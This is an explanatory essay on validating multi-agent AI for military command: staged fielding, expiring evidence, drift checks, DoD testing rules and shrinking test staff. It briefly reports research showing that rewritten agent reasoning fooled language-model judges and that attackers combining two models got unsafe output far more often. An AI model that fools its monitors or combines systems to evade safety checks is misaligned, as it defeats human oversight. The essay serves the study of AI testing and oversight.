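| Combination | Testers have measured how far the agents' joint performance departs from what separate tests predicted. |
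| Interfaces | Testers can read and test the messages that agents send one another. |
| Tracing errors | Testers can find the agent that caused a failure and know how its error spread. |
| Emergence | Testers can detect abilities or goals that appear only when the agents work together. |

The claim about combination can also be tested by prediction. If three agents are each right 95% of the time and fail independently, all three should be right about 86% of the time. If the combined system is right only 70% of the time, the way the agents work together accounts for the other 16 points. Testers can then vary the arrangement, such as which agent reports to which. Richard and colleagues cite research in which the software framework connecting the agents affected results about as much as the choice of model.

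Testers can check the claim about tracing errors by deliberately introducing one. For example, they might change a launcher's position in one message and see whether later agents flag the new position as doubtful or repeat it with more confidence.

The strongest of the ten is probably the one about enforceable limits, because checking an action against a written rule is much easier than judging a whole plan. But it covers only limits that can be written as rules for software to enforce, such as "no strike without approval", which leaves out instructions like "avoid needless escalation".

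Several of the other claims depend on weak methods. Testers often use a language model to judge long records of an agent's work. Richard and colleagues cite an experiment by Khalifa and colleagues in which rewriting an agent's stated reasoning, without changing its actions, raised the judges' false-positive rate by up to 90%. They also cite Kaliyev and Maryanskyy's review of ten recent designs for coordinating agents. In seven of the designs, the reported effect was smaller than the normal variation between runs.

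Models that pass safety tests separately can still be unsafe when used together. In an experiment by Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt, attackers got unsafe output from each of two models less than 3% of the time, but succeeded 43% of the time when they combined the two. The attackers chose that combination to cause harm, so 43% is not an estimate of the failure rate in a military headquarters.

Even if all ten claims held, they would not show that officers can supervise the system. Richard and colleagues leave that question out because answering it requires experiments on people, and because testers must measure how reliable a system is before anyone can judge whether officers trust it the right amount. They also leave the pass marks to whoever decides to field the system.

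### Staged fielding and evidence that expires

Some evidence can only come from real use, so commanders must keep reviewing the decision to field a system. Fielding it in stages limits the harm while they learn. The system might start in a shadow trial. One unit could then use its advice on fixed targets, and later on mobile launchers, before other units receive it. Testers predict the error rate before each stage, and the system moves to the next stage only if the prediction holds and the rate is acceptable.

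Suppose each unit makes 20 decisions a day with the tool, and 2% of them contain a serious, unexpected error. After 15 days, one unit would have made about six such errors in 300 decisions, while 30 units starting together would have made about 180. Starting with one unit would be enough to reveal the problem, though 300 decisions without a serious error could not rule out a rarer failure.

Evidence also needs an expiry date. The result for version 3 should lapse on a fixed day, or earlier if a new model, a new data source or an ally's system joins the network, or if the enemy changes its methods. Richard and colleagues would also have evidence expire when measured behaviour changes, and they take examples from aviation and nuclear power. They want a named owner for the remaining uncertainty, so that someone is responsible for acting when evidence expires.

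To detect a change in behaviour, engineers can keep a copy of the system as testers approved it and, each week, give it and the fielded version the same 200 real problems. If the approved copy repeats its own choice 95% of the time when given the same problem again, but the fielded version matches it only 80% of the time, the fielded version's behaviour has probably changed. Experts still have to examine the disagreements, because the change may be an improvement. The fielded version may have learned, for example, that a bridge is down.

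Comparing each month with the frozen copy is safer than comparing it only with the month before, because the copy is a fixed reference. If accuracy falls by one point a month, an alarm set for a three-point monthly drop will never sound, although the tool loses 12 points in a year. Richard and colleagues identify the main open question as how large a change should trigger a new test or a withdrawal. Nobody has yet tried most of their proposed methods in military command.

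### What official rules require

US rules for simulations already contain much of this programme. DoD Manual 5000.102 requires testers to collect live data in a way that minimises extrapolation. Where they have no live data, they can vary the model's inputs, compare it with a more detailed model or ask experts, but they may be unable to accredit the model for those conditions. They may sometimes use physical laws to extend results, provided they state the limitations and calculate the uncertainty. These rules are sensible, but physical laws are little help in predicting what a tired crew or an enemy commander will do.

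The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) sets the equivalent rules for AI. Testers must keep test data that developers never see, including examples unlike the training data. Programme managers must state in advance what will trigger new tests after fielding, and testers must support ways to return a system to an earlier version if it performs badly.

But this manual focuses on supervised learning, in which software learns from labelled examples, as in object recognition. It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature, so it doesn't cover the kind of software that won AlphaDogfight, or language models such as Claude. For tests during development, programmes also have the Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025). *Developmental Test & Evaluation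 of Artificial Intelligence Enabled Systems*, from the office responsible for the guidebook, describes the necessary methods and tools as "still emerging".

The Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the US military, began trying to fill part of this gap in March 2026. Peck reports that the unit asked companies for a common test system that could assess new models as they come out, using benchmarks designed for particular missions. The unit wanted the system to compare people alone, AI alone and the two together, to simulate failing networks and attacks on the AI, and to favour no vendor.

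Comparing people, AI and teams of both improves on testing software alone, and continuous assessment would help keep the evidence current as new versions are released. But Peck's account describes a request for proposals, not a working system. It also mentions no tests lasting weeks, so a model could pass every benchmark without anyone learning how a crew uses it after two weeks.

NATO's policy is more general. Callahan explains that its revised AI strategy of July 2024 sets out six principles, including reliability and governability, and is meant to put all AI systems through a verifiable testing and validation framework. He recommends adding domain-specific tests, teams that try to fool the AI, and repeated testing with operational data. British guidance probably has the same difficulty with agents as American guidance, since Richard and colleagues' review covered both.

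### Testing capacity and the 30-day target

Validation rules need staff to apply them, and the Pentagon office that oversees realistic tests of major weapons has lost about half its authorised civilian posts. According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation had 89 such posts in May 2025, 30 a month later and 45 by January 2026. Its list of programmes shrank from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025, but the number of programmes per post still rose from about 3.0 to 3.8.

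The reorganisation streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff told GAO that they had taken on more programmes, or programmes outside their expertise, and that weapons were now more likely to be delivered with undocumented shortfalls. The staff have an interest in arguing for a larger office, though GAO also concluded that the cuts had reduced the office's capacity.

A separate office that oversees the responsible use of AI had filled only three of its ten authorised positions by February 2026, according to Oliverio (2026) in *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions*. The individual services do most of the work, so those three people did not have to test all 378 reported uses of AI themselves. In its October 2026 review, GAO recommended that the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer address these staffing needs and define roles in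 the forum where officials resolve AI problems. It also asked Congress to consider ordering the department to carry out earlier recommendations.

The January 2026 strategy's 30-day target for adopting new models puts more pressure on these offices. War on the Rocks reports that the strategy also lets a Barrier Removal Board waive test requirements that the law does not impose. A presidential memorandum in June repeated the 30-day target and called for reliable, controllable AI. It ordered standard testing methods and a reserve of outside experts, but didn't assign any office to do the checking or fund it. The department missed its July deadline for the first demonstrations of its priority AI projects.

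A 14-day trial fits into 30 days, leaving 16 for preparation and analysis, but a trial as long as the campaign against Iran does not. Testers can save time by deciding in advance which results will still apply when the model changes. Results about data links, maps and the crew's workload may carry over, but error rates and the crew's ability to catch mistakes need to be measured again.

US medical regulators already let makers of some devices agree on a limited range of future changes in advance, and Richard and colleagues suggest borrowing this practice. The new model could then start on day 30 with a narrow claim, such as help with fixed targets for up to a week, and the claim could be widened later if the evidence supported it. The 30-day target would be compatible with good validation if adoption meant a limited first stage like this, but not if it meant replacing the old model everywhere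 at once.

### Learning through early use

Supporters of faster fielding have good arguments. War on the Rocks, which criticises current testing capacity, agrees that many old barriers were long overdue for removal. Certifying that a system is secure enough for a government network can take 12 to 18 months, while models change every few weeks, so the completed evidence may describe a model that nobody uses any more. Marcus Jones's *After DOT&E* (2025) treats the reorganisation of the operational testing office as a chance to combine speed and innovation with the confidence of the troops who will use the weapons.

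Delaying a tool for further validation can also do harm that tests don't measure. If the tool would raise the share of good decisions from 85% to 90%, every 1,000 decisions made without it include 50 more bad ones than they would with it. And some problems, such as the enemy's response, may appear only in use.

The reply is that a force learns little from using AI unless somebody records what happened, and the campaign against Iran has produced no public error rate. War on the Rocks adds that the Pentagon often can't train AI on data from its own operations because its vendor contracts don't secure the rights. Early failures can also slow adoption, since crews stop using systems they don't trust, and errors may kill civilians before the force learns from them.

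Earlier and more frequent testing would partly answer both arguments. In a separate report on weapons testing, GAO made 13 recommendations, including that testers help plan programmes from the start, test repeatedly and keep collecting feedback from users. The department agreed with seven, partly agreed with five and rejected one. GAO reported that, as of March 2026, the department planned to revise its testing policies by the end of the year.

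The case for early use is strongest when crews can see and correct a mistake quickly, as when software suggests a delivery route for spare parts. A force could field such a tool within days and learn from every delivery. The case is much weaker for choosing targets near civilians, where investigators may need months to establish what a strike hit. A shadow trial could begin the day a new model comes out and give the force much of the experience it would gain from early use, before anyone fires on the model's advice.
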